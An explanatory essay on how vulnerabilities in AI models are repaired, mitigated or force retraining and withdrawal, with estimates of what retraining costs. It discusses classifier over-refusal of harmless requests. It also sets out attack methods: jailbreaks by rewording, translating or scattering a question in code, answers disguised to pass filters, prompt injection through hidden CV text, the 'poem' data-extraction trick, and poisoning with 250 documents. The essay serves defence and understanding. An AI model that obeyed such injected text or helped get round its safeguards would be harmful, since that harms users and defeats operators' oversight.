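# Retraining, suspending and decommissioning AI models that have vulnerabilities

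## What a vulnerability in an AI model is, and where it can be repaired

A vulnerability in an AI model is a property of the trained model that lets someone make it behave harmfully or against its operator's intent. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to build a weapon but do so when the user rewords the question, or text on a product page might make a shopping assistant buy the more expensive item. Companies fix known security flaws in ordinary software with patches, which are small, local changes that engineers can check and that leave the program's other behaviour unchanged. Developers often can't repair an AI model this way, because the flaw lies in what the model has learned. They may have to train the model again, and until the new version is ready, the organisation running the old one has to decide whether to keep it in service. Suspension means taking a deployed model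 out of service temporarily, decommissioning means doing so permanently, and withdrawal covers both.

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich write in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (October 2026) that most software patches change a few lines of code, whereas light repairs to a language model are unreliable and sometimes only hide the vulnerability better. They argue that a developer who wants to be certain the flaw is gone has to retrain the model from scratch. This claim is about flaws in one part of an AI product, so it helps to know what the parts are.

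### How a model is made

People write ordinary programs line by line, but an AI model is produced by training. It is a large network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, training algorithms adjust these numbers when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The final weights determine how the model responds. As Zingg and colleagues point out, nothing in the weights links clearly to a given behaviour, so an engineer cannot find a line of code that makes a model obey a malicious web page.

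Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model huge quantities of text, images or sound for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet a usable assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one through fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Chatbots learn to refuse dangerous requests mostly during post-training.

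Before deployment, the developer builds a system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. A system may also include a safety classifier, which is a separate, smaller model that blocks harmful requests or answers. Some developers let customers use the model only over the internet, while others publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

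### The software, the weights and the surrounding system

A flaw can be in the software that runs the model, in which case an ordinary patch can fix it without changing the model's weights. Zingg and colleagues mention models on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing them, that come with malicious code in the scripts that load them. Someone who reads the script can find the code and delete it. Such repairs can be very effective, as with SQL injection, a flaw known in web applications for nearly 30 years. The attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. A chat service that keeps its conversations in a database could have this flaw like any other website. Developers can fix it with parameterised queries, which are written so that the database can never interpret a user's input as a command. David C notes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may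 be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that SQL injection is now rare in websites.

Flaws in the weights behave differently, as a case from November 2023 shows. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* describes what happened when researchers asked the chatbot to repeat the word "poem" forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and began to emit passages from its training data, including a real person's email address and phone number. The researchers recovered several megabytes of this data for about $200. They confirmed the source by matching the output against some ten terabytes of text from the internet. In their strongest set-up, more than 5% of ChatGPT's output was copied verbatim, in runs of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).

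OpenAI could easily stop that trick, for instance with a filter against prompts that repeat a word many times, and SecurityWeek reported that the attack no longer worked. But the researchers distinguished the exploit, the repeated word, from the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised its training data and an odd enough prompt could extract it. A filter leaves the memorised text in the model, so it is a mitigation, a measure that makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it. The later conference paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), described two separate attacks that undo a model's post-training and recover thousands of training examples, which is roughly what one would expect if the flaw can be exploited in more than one way.

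The surrounding system can also be at fault, typically because it gives the model too much power. For example, if an assistant reads incoming email and can also send files, any stranger who emails it may be able to steer the file-sending tool. David C recommends reducing the model's privileges to those of a given party while it processes that party's material, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Programmers can enforce this rule in ordinary code and test it. The model is still just as easy to confuse, but an attacker gains much less by confusing it.

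A single incident may have one cause that a programmer can fix in an afternoon and another in the model's weights. Much of the disagreement over whether AI flaws are "fixable" seems to me to come from people looking at different causes.

### Kinds of vulnerability in the weights

Leakage of training data, as in the ChatGPT case, is one of the five kinds of vulnerability that matter most here. The oldest in the research literature is the manipulated input, or adversarial example. Adding a pattern of noise to a picture, too faint for a person to notice, can make an image classifier misidentify an object it had recognised. Researchers have studied this for over a decade but have made little progress on robustness, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute.

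A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that such attacks have become harder, but that users can still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Translating the request can also work. Zingg and colleagues review evidence that jailbreaks succeed more often in languages that are scarce in the training data, probably because the model has learned enough of the language to answer a request but not enough to recognise it as harmful.

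In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. He argues that the resemblance to SQL injection is misleading, because a database can keep commands separate from data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. There is therefore no boundary between commands and data for a parameterised query to enforce.

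Backdoors are harmful behaviours that someone plants in a model and that appear only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. One way to plant them is to put poisoned documents on the public web, where developers collect training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents this takes. They pretrained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on text that included documents pairing a trigger with gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish in response to the trigger when the training text included 250 such documents, but not when it included 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

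Gibberish is a mild harm. The experiments also stop at 13 billion weights, so extending the number 250 to the largest commercial models is a guess. The team did find the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the success of a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

### The CSET brief of 2022

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to explain how vulnerabilities in machine learning differ from those in traditional software. Lohn and Hoffman named four differences. They wrote before ChatGPT existed, mostly about image recognition and similar systems, and some of the differences have held up better than others.

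The brief first argues that vulnerabilities in AI models may be harder to patch than traditional ones. A traditional vulnerability usually comes from a programming mistake, which can be corrected in one place. Data shape an AI model, so there is seldom one place to correct. The brief cites a competition to harden image classifiers. After additional training on over a billion images, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and manipulated images still fooled it more than half the time. OpenAI had by then decided to leave a known bug in GPT-3, an earlier language model, rather than retrain it. Nothing since has overturned the claim that AI models may be harder to patch, and Zingg and colleagues make it again, in stronger terms, about the language models of 2026.

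Lohn and Hoffman therefore conclude that many systems will be inherently vulnerable, meaning that the vendor knows about the flaw but does not or cannot fix it. A complete fix may not exist, retraining may cost too much, or the safer model may perform too badly. The defence may also create another vulnerability, as when protection against images that hide a tank makes it easier to forge images in which a tank appears. They compare such systems to the old Windows XP machines that left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017.

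People don't agree on what counts as a flaw, and a company can regard a property of its model as normal operation even when the people it harms consider it a vulnerability. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, the report of an expert workshop, ask whether wearing sunglasses to defeat facial recognition is an attack or just something people do. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' rules for reporting vulnerabilities, found that over 80% of the relevant policies accept reports of data poisoning and model extraction, but that seven vendors exclude attacks that result from "expected model behavior".

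The brief's third difference was that vulnerabilities can be specific to each user. A phone that adapts its face recognition to its owner may fall for an image that has no effect on anyone else's phone. This was a fair description of personalised systems, but it fits large chatbots poorly, since one set of weights may serve millions of people and the word "poem" worked on the shared model. Zingg and colleagues also report that attacks developed on models with open weights can transfer to other models, including some unrelated ones. The brief's claim still applies to people who download open weights and fine-tune their own copies. A repair to the original model may not fit those copies, or may break them.

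Lohn and Hoffman's last claim, that working attacks on machine learning are "less practically useful" than attacks on software, is the most out of date. Their reasons were that a pattern painted on a missile launcher to fool a camera fails if a single frame from the wrong angle reveals the launcher, and that published attacks tended to assume access that a real attacker would first have to gain. In April 2023, Musser and colleagues still found that attacks had mostly occurred in research settings. Seven months later, researchers extracted personal data from ChatGPT using the same access as any customer. Attacks through text also don't depend on lighting or camera angle. In December 2025, David C wrote that prompt injection attacks are "regularly reported" in systems that use generative AI, although he does not separate researchers' demonstrations from crimes, and he says a large wave of breaches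 may still come.

In the brief, Lohn and Hoffman relied on this dated claim to recommend that researchers publish more working exploits for machine learning, which they considered less dangerous than exploits for software. The team that studied ChatGPT instead gave OpenAI a draft and waited the standard 90 days before publishing.

### The argument for retraining or withdrawal

If the brief and its successors are right about patching, a chain of reasoning leads from the discovery of a flaw to the question of whether the model should stay in service:

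1. The flaw is in the weights.
2. No local change reliably removes it.
3. So the developer must retrain the model.
4. Retraining is slow and costly, and may fail.
5. Meanwhile the operator must run a vulnerable model, restrict it or withdraw it.
6. If no repair is feasible, that choice becomes permanent.

Zingg and colleagues come close to asserting the first four in one passage. Musser and colleagues pose the fifth as a practical question of whether to take a vulnerable system offline or leave it in place with mitigations. They expected developers to be more likely to leave systems with known vulnerabilities running.

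The premises don't all apply to every flaw. The first is false of the malicious loading script and of the email assistant with too many privileges. Whether the fourth holds depends on the kind of vulnerability. A developer who has found the poisoned documents can leave them out of the next training run. But Zingg and colleagues observe that a language model may produce unsafe output even when its data and training process are sound, and then it is unclear what retraining should correct. The fifth requires that somebody can withdraw the model, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model because the developer cannot recall the copies.

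The step from the second premise to the third is the most open to dispute. It holds if the flaw must be eliminated, but mitigations may be enough if the risk only has to be tolerable. Ordinary computing has relied on mitigations for years. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors with no general patch, and the Border Gateway Protocol, the insecure system that networks on the Internet use to exchange information about where to send traffic. Engineers patch the exploits they can, make attacks harder and add further layers of defence. The protocol remains in use because the Internet depends on it too heavily to replace it. Sinha and colleagues think AI systems are not yet that hard to replace. On prompt injection, David C concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation, it may not be a good use for a language model.

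## Patches, filters and edits: repairs that leave most of the model as it was

The case for retraining depends on the premise that no local change reliably removes a flaw in the weights. Local changes that developers can try include putting a filter around the model, rewriting a few of its weights, training it to forget something, and taking away the tools that make it dangerous.

Lohn and Hoffman's account of ordinary patches suggests four conditions. A patch should change only a small part of the program. It should stop the attack and any variants that exploit the same mistake. Users should be able to check that nobody has altered it, and vendors usually publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for this purpose. Finally, it should not harm anything else the program does. Even ordinary patches don't always meet this last condition. The fixes for Spectre, for example,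 made computers run more slowly.

### Safety classifiers

Safety classifiers leave the main model's weights unchanged. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explain how they train theirs. They begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless subjects. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals counts as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers for each subject. The developers then translate and reword the examples, wrap some in known jailbreaks, and fine-tune a language model on them to tell harmful from harmless.

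The system uses two such filters. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer while the main model is writing it. After every token, the second filter estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Developers choose a filter's threshold, and a stricter one misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement about a Claude model released that June, says the company deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may then get some of these requests past the filter, but not the dangerous ones.

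Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a first version of the filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly every question in a domain. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed because a software bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer. Engineers can patch such a bug in the usual way. A worse problem was that the filters refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

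Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version of the filters, focused on chemical weapons. In automated tests using attack methods the filters had not been trained on, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. These are good figures, but this version was tested only with automated attacks. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the earlier version, which refused 44% of traffic.

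A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) presented the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The paper first describes how attackers beat the older filters. Some scattered a forbidden question through the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others told the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents food flavourings, so that the answer appeared harmless to a filter that checked it without the question. The new filter therefore checks the question and answer together. To save computing, a simpler check called a linear probe screens everything first. It computes a weighted sum of signals that the main model already produces while writing, and passes about 5.5% of traffic on to the full filter.

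People attacked this system about 198,000 times over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk flaw, meaning a technique that got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The older filters had 13 such flaws in 695,000 attempts, so the rate fell from about 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, although a rate based on one flaw is very uncertain. The new filters need 3.5% as much computing as the older ones.

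In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier paper's 0.38%, which probably overstates the improvement. The 0.38% was an increase over the main model's own refusals, and the team's implementation of the older filters refused only 0.073%.

According to a footnote in the same paper, expert attackers outside the bounty programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, on which the bounty hunters had found none. A clean result from a bounty programme therefore shows that an attack is difficult, but doesn't rule it out. Jailbreaks may also make the model's answers worse. Two jailbreaks of the kind that beat the older filters cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The team expects that attackers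 can find others that reduce accuracy less.

By the four conditions, a classifier is local and does little harm to most users, though chemists and biologists get more of the false refusals. A developer can check it against known attacks. It isn't a complete repair, because the main model keeps its dangerous knowledge and will still give it to anyone who gets past the filter.

### Updating a filter after a new jailbreak

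Some researchers accept that jailbreaks will keep getting through and try to shorten the time each one works. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer can block a new attack after seeing a single example of it. A language model writes 1,000 imitations of the example, aimed at other harmful requests. The developer then fine-tunes the input filter on these imitations and on harmless requests, so that it doesn't become too strict.

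The team tried this on six types of jailbreak and three language models. After one example of each type, the success rate of further attacks of the same type fell more than 240-fold. On new variants, such as a request in Morse code where the example had used a Caesar cipher, it fell more than 15-fold. Much of the gain came from the imitations, since the average success rate was 12% without them and about 1.3% with the full 1,000 per type. Filters that only searched for text patterns worked well against the original attacks but much less well against the variants.

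After a 15-fold reduction, an attacker who varies the technique still succeeds about one-sixteenth as often as before, and trying again takes little effort. Peng and colleagues also chose the variants in advance, and they acknowledge that attackers who know how the filter adapts may design attacks around it.

The team also says that rapid response makes sense only under three conditions. Someone must notice the new jailbreak, which is easier if well-meaning people tend to find the same techniques as criminals and report them. The developer must update the filter quickly. And a single failure must not do much harm, because the first users of a new jailbreak get through. The approach suits cases such as a chatbot being tricked into swearing. Where one answer could cause a catastrophe, the team says that rapid response alone may not be enough.

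Anthropic made a repair of this kind in June 2026, when it trained a new classifier within three weeks. Anthropic says the classifier blocks a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Adding a few more training examples does not stop every attack, however. The disguised answers got past the 2025 filters because the output filter had no access to the question, and Anthropic had to change the filter's design.

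### Editing the weights

Filters leave the flaw in place. An alternative would be to find the faulty weights and change only those, but research on this has mostly concerned facts that models have learned. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a language model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They corrupted the words "Space Needle" inside the model so that it lost the answer, then restored its internal signals one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Signals in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, were important.

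Each of these layers contains a matrix, which is a grid of weights. The team's editing method, ROME, treats one such matrix, W, as a lookup table. Multiplying W by a list of numbers that represents the subject (the key, k) gives another list that represents what the model associates with it (the value, Wk). To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". They then replace W with a new matrix:

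W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the key for the Space Needle now produces the value for Paris. For any other key k′, the output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk′. The matrix C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the model normally uses. Including C keeps this unwanted change small on average, but the change is rarely zero, so each edit slightly disturbs other facts.

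*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents a second method, MEMIT, which edits many facts at once. It computes one joint update and spreads it over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before. When ROME edited the same facts one by one, the model gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

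Later tests of model editing gave worse results than MEMIT's reported numbers, which make an edit look much like a patch. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made long sequences of edits to the same model. With ROME, the model slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit crippled it. They report the same two phases for MEMIT. They also found that edits were often incomplete. When they took a question whose answer they had successfully edited and turned it into a sentence to finish, the model failed to give the new answer in about 70% of cases.

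Studies disagree about how general the damage from editing is. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) retracts a claim from its earlier draft that editing the weights always causes cumulative harm. In its tests, ROME collapsed within 25 edits, while MEMIT preserved its edits and unrelated facts on GPT-J. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which edited medical knowledge, found that MEMIT caused marked losses on a broad multiple-choice exam within 50 edits, while a newer method, AlphaEdit, stayed fairly stable. The tests measure different things, and a model can keep its facts while losing other abilities. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that MEMIT hardly affected how well GPT-2 XL predicted ordinary text but still shifted its outputs away from the original model's. Pruning some weights also reversed many of the edits, so those old facts were still in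 the model.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the side effects of editing. A layer's internal signals vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the signal by c along a direction where its typical size is s, the relative disturbance is R = |c|/s. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction is more than 100 million times as strong as the weakest, so the same small shift can be negligible in one direction and swamp the normal signal in another. The theory doesn't establish that the weak directions matter to the model's behaviour. The team relies on experiments to show that, and in them editing consistently damaged core abilities. A simple alternative, storing the corrected facts outside the model and retrieving them when needed, did better in every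 condition they tested.

ROME and MEMIT are also hard to apply to some vulnerabilities, because each edit must specify a subject, a relation and a new answer. A memorised phone number fits that format, but a tendency to obey instructions hidden in web pages or a jailbreak that works in many wordings does not. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether an edit could remove such a flaw, though they suggest that a developer who tried would have to retest the whole model.

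### Unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as personal data or weapon-making instructions, without a new training run. *K-Bench* (2026) compares thirteen methods and describes two families. Some methods change the weights, for instance by running training in reverse on the unwanted text, and risk damaging the model's general ability. Others leave the weights alone and alter the input or the internal signals while the model runs, which may only suppress the unwanted output without removing the knowledge. Both are approximate, unlike exact unlearning, which retrains part of a system without the unwanted data.

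An obvious test of unlearning is to ask the model about the removed subject. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a harder one. They collected facts that could not be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and questioned it about another 157. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, relearning the 628 facts would not help the model answer questions about the other 157.

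It helped Llama 3 regain at least 88% of its earlier accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, whichever of the three unlearning methods had been used. The questions were multiple choice, so some of that accuracy is luck, but guessing alone would not bring the scores so close to their original level. One of the methods, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise −L(forget) + α·L(retain), where L measures the model's errors on each set of text and α sets the balance. This raises errors on the unwanted text while limiting them elsewhere. A model can meet that goal by no longer producing the answer, even though the answer is still in its weights.

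Later studies have mostly reached similar conclusions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities, and likens unlearning to ordinary safety training in that both hide knowledge. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that 200 training steps restored nearly all the performance that unlearning had removed on hazardous biology questions, and that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood such attacks.

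Newer unlearning methods slow the recovery of removed knowledge. The technique in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) leaves markedly less cybersecurity knowledge for an attacker to regain. The one in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists relearning better than older methods but falls short of retraining. The method in *BLADE* (2026) beat seven others in one comparison, but its results worsened after a single pass of training on the forgotten text.

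An attacker has to train the model further to carry out these attacks. Someone with a copy of the weights can do that, but an ordinary customer of a hosted chatbot can't. If a provider lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, it can reapply the unlearning update afterwards. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* found that this takes little compute and is partly effective. Unlearning may therefore be a useful mitigation for hosted models, though an incomplete one. Deeb and Roger cite earlier cases in which a new question format or a hand-written jailbreak was enough to draw out the supposedly removed knowledge.

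### Limits on tools and access

Restricting what a model can do doesn't change what it has learned. Removing an email assistant's file-sending tool, for example, is a local change and easy to check, because no wording of a malicious email can bring the tool back. But the assistant could still write a false summary or leak the contents through another tool. Restricting tools also doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for making weapons.

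When a repair removes a feature, the effect on other behaviour is at least easy to see. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of phone owners, who can turn off face unlocking or decide which sensitive data is too risky to keep on the device. They expected such decisions to pass increasingly from vendors to users and their security teams.

A developer can also limit who uses the model. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. Restricting access leaves the model as capable of harm as before but reduces the number of people who could misuse it. Its success depends on how well the developer vets those people.

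### When a filter can do the work of a patch

One can argue that a developer doesn't need to find a true patch for a model that people can reach only through its servers, because users have no access to the weights and a filter can control which requests get through. The developer can update the filter in days and protect everyone at once, whereas users of ordinary software often have to install a patch themselves. Ordinary software also has undiscovered flaws, and a fix for one flaw still counts as a patch even if an attacker may soon find another.

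This argument is strong, and it seems right for many jailbreaks of hosted chatbots. If a failure does little harm and the developer watches for new attacks, a well-maintained filter provides most of the protection people want from a patch. The premise that no local change removes the flaw may still be true, but it doesn't make retraining necessary.

A software patch can stop variants of an attack more reliably than a filter can. A parameterised query corrects the mistake that made SQL injection possible, so rewording the attack doesn't help. A filter blocks some of the ways to reach a weakness that is still in the model, so the next jailbreak can exploit the same weakness. Filters also work best on harms that a developer can describe in advance, such as questions about nerve agents. The trigger of a backdoor that nobody has found is much harder to describe.

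Filters also still block some harmless requests. A false refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 in every million, and researchers in the filtered subjects will be affected disproportionately. Each hurried update can increase the number, as the Fable 5 classifier did.

The argument also holds only if the filter is always in place. Anyone who downloads open weights can run the model without it, and so can a thief who copies the weights of a closed model. Only a change to the weights helps with those copies, but a few hundred steps of further training can undo most of the effect of unlearning.

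## What retraining involves and what it costs

When a filter or an edit is not enough, the developer has to retrain the model. This can take an afternoon or several months, depending on how early in training the flaw began.

### Degrees of retraining

The lightest form of retraining is fine-tuning on corrective examples. The developer collects prompts that expose the flaw, writes the correct answer to each, and continues training from the current weights. For example, if a chatbot refuses requests for nerve agent instructions in English but answers them in Zulu, the developer can train it on harmful Zulu requests paired with refusals. Fine-tuning suits flaws like this, where post-training taught the right behaviour but on too narrow a range of prompts.

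A more extensive option is to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and repeat everything after it. This makes sense if the flaw entered during post-training, for example because someone slipped poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data or because reinforcement learning rewarded the wrong answers. The developer goes back to the base model, which predates the flaw, and reruns post-training with the data or rewards corrected. This avoids repeating pretraining, which is usually the most expensive stage.

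Full retraining starts again from random weights, with the data or method corrected. It may be needed when the pretraining data contains poisoned documents or private records, because a developer can delete them from the dataset but can't subtract their effect from the weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Nobody has a good way to measure how a single example changed the weights of a large network. Each training step also starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced, so an early example influences everything after it. Training is partly random too, because the computer draws examples in random order. If the developer has no checkpoint from before the unwanted example, Bourtoule and colleagues consider retraining without it the most convincing way to show that its influence is gone.

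Bourtoule and colleagues were concerned with people's legal right to have their data erased, which they took to mean that the data may have no remaining influence on the model. They note that this standard is far stricter than a poisoned model requires, because the developer then only has to undo the harm. A lighter repair might therefore be enough for a backdoor if the developer knows the trigger and can check that it no longer works. A developer who suspects poisoning but hasn't found the trigger can't run that check.

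### A worked example

A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing that a training run needs, in arithmetic operations:

training compute = 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those models the estimate includes only the weights used.

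Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run takes 6.25 million chip-hours. On 10,000 chips, it takes about 26 days, and at $2 per chip-hour it costs $12.5 million.

Fine-tuning the same model on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 417 chip-hours. That costs roughly $830, which is 15,000 times less, and 64 chips could finish it in under seven hours. The claim that retraining is slow and costly therefore applies to its heavier forms, not to the computing needed for fine-tuning.

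These illustrative inputs are close to current figures. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They also assume that the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, does useful work at 15% to 35% of its theoretical speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 1.5 to 3.5 × 10¹⁴. The example's 4 × 10¹⁴ is therefore optimistic for this chip, although the H100 sold elsewhere has faster memory and connections. On 10,000 chips, the example run would take 30 days and cost about $11 million with their most favourable figures, or 70 days and about $51 million with their least favourable.

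### What the formula leaves out

Before retraining on corrected data, the developer has to find the bad data. A text search will find a memorised phone number. But if nobody knows a backdoor's trigger, the developer may be looking for a few hundred documents among billions. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

Full retraining produces only a base model, so the developer also has to repeat post-training. The reinforcement learning in this stage uses chips inefficiently because the model must write out its answers before the developer's system can score them. The developer then has to rerun the safety tests, since the results for the old weights don't apply to the new ones.

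*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run, once experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning are included. In the example, computing would therefore cost $15 million to $50 million. That excludes pay for research staff, which, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the whole cost of the four models the paper studied in detail. Retraining would probably cost less than these ratios suggest, because the developer already has a method that works.

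The price of chip time may also understate what a company gives up by retraining a model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic treats its computing capacity as a single pool, and customers want more than it can supply. Using existing chips for an unplanned training run would therefore take them from customers or from work on the next model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent about $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, or nearly $7 of revenue per dollar spent. At that average, chips that cost $12.5 million to rent could have brought in about $85 million. This probably overstates the loss, because the company could take the chips from research instead, or rent extra ones at short notice, though it says those usually cost more.

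Retraining adds little to a company's costs if it uses chips that the company must pay for anyway and would otherwise leave idle. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments, which it largely owes however much capacity it uses. But there is currently no sign that Anthropic has capacity to spare.

Retraining can also delay the next product. Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that it had postponed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its protections against weight theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Anthropic wasn't retraining a model, but a 26-day repeat run on the same chips would hold up the next model for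 about as long.

### What frontier developers spend

The largest models cost far more to train than the example. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used 246 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours to train Grok 4, about 39 times as many as in the example, at a cost of $490 million. The estimate assumes a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, which supports the example's $2, and a second method based on the falling value of the hardware gave the same total. But the number of chip-hours is based on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

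Grok 4's cost roughly fits an older trend. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They estimated that the run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, covering energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying the hardware outright cost an estimated $800 million. At the same growth rate, a $40 million run would have risen to about $310 million by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. The team projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by the start of 2027.

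Company accounts show much larger sums, but most of the money doesn't go on final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, which published their spending when they went public, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on things like trial runs, generating artificial training data, and models the companies never released.

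Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learns what works from a leading company could copy its results for a fraction of the original cost. A developer repeating its own training run knows even more about what works. So if the developer only has to correct the data, the cost of the final training run is a better guide to the cost of retraining than the research budget is. If the repair needs a new training method, the developer also has to do some new experiments.

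Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion spent in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If final training runs made up the same share of that $5.93 billion as at the other three companies, they cost between about $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion over six months, spread across several models. This is a rough guess, because Anthropic doesn't publish the split and including its own use of Claude inflates the estimate.

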